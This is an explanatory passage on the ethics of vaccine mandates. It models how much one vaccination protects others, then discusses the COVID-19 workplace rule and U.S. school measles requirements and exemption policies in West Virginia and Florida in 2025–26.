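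Both arguments assume that the vaccine protects other people. The expected number of deaths among others that one vaccination prevents is roughly

*q* × *k* × *f* × *e*

where *q* is the chance that the person would otherwise catch the disease, *k* is the number of people she would infect, *f* is each one's chance of dying, and *e* is the share of those infections that the vaccine prevents. Suppose that *q* is 30 per cent, *k* is 2 and *f* is 0.2 per cent.

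| Infections of others prevented (*e*) | Vaccinations needed to prevent one death among others |
|---|---|
| 90% | 930 |
| 50% | 1,700 |
| 10% | 8,300 |
| 0% | No number is enough |

At 10 per cent, the vaccine might still be excellent for the person who gets it, but nearly all the lives it saves would be those of vaccinated people, and a mandate would be more like a seat belt law. Tetanus is at the bottom of the table because people catch it from dirty wounds, not from each other. The Czech government could require that vaccine because it was protecting children, whose parents were deciding for them, but a tetanus mandate for adults would be plainly paternalistic.

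The COVID-19 vaccines became less effective at protecting others as the virus changed. They reduced transmission considerably at first, but protection against infection with the Omicron variant, which scientists identified in November 2021, faded within months. Protection against severe illness lasted longer. A few weeks before Omicron appeared, OSHA had published its estimate that its rule would save 6,500 lives. It justified the rule mainly by the danger to unvaccinated workers themselves. Many of the lives saved would presumably have been those workers' own, so the total overstates how strongly the harm principle supported the rule.

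A good vaccine that is available to anyone also lowers *f*, because the people who are most worried can protect themselves. On Kamm's view, the unvaccinated still have a duty to protect others, because a person who poses a threat has more responsibility than the potential victim even when precautions would burden both equally. But the remaining victims are mostly people who chose the risk, people whose immune systems don't respond to the vaccine, and children too young to have it. The last two groups have the strongest claim to protection, and a mandate for hospitals and nurseries would protect them with less coercion than a mandate for every large employer. Supporters of broader mandates could reply that unvaccinated patients fill hospital beds that others need. This is a real harm during a surge, but it supports only a temporary mandate. At other times, this reply is the same as the argument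 about the cost of the ambulance.

### Which children may stay unvaccinated?

Measles is near the top of the table. Two doses of the vaccine prevent about 97 per cent of cases, the disease spreads extremely easily, and babies usually can't have their first dose until they are a year old. American states have long required children to have this and other vaccines to attend school. At the start of 2025, all but five states allowed exemptions for religious or personal reasons.

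Several governments have since tried to loosen the rules. In January 2025 West Virginia's governor, Patrick Morrisey, ordered the state to allow religious exemptions, which its vaccination law didn't mention. A judge sided with families who wanted them, but in December the state's supreme court put that ruling on hold. In September 2025 Florida's surgeon general, Joseph Ladapo, announced a plan to end every vaccine mandate in the state and compared the mandates to slavery. On its own, his department could propose dropping four vaccines, including those for chickenpox and hepatitis B, but ending the requirements for measles and polio would take a legislative vote. In January 2026 the federal government reduced the number of vaccines it recommends for every child from 17 to 11. That didn't change any state's school rules directly, though some states base theirs on federal advice.

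Ladapo's comparison is hard to take seriously because a parent in Florida could already get a religious exemption by signing a form. This exemption removes most of the coercion, and it leads to few deaths as long as few people use it. In the 2024–25 school year, a record 3.6 per cent of American kindergartners had an exemption from at least one vaccine, and about 92.5 per cent had received their measles vaccines. Health officials aim for 95 per cent, the level at which outbreaks usually die out.

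The first few exemptions therefore do almost no harm, but later ones do more, especially when the families live near each other. A state could allow exemptions freely where coverage is high and restrict them where it falls. This would follow the principle of using the least restrictive means and save more lives than a uniform exemption. But two families with the same religious objection would then have different rights because of what their neighbours had decided, and the family in the town with low coverage could fairly say that its beliefs were no less sincere.
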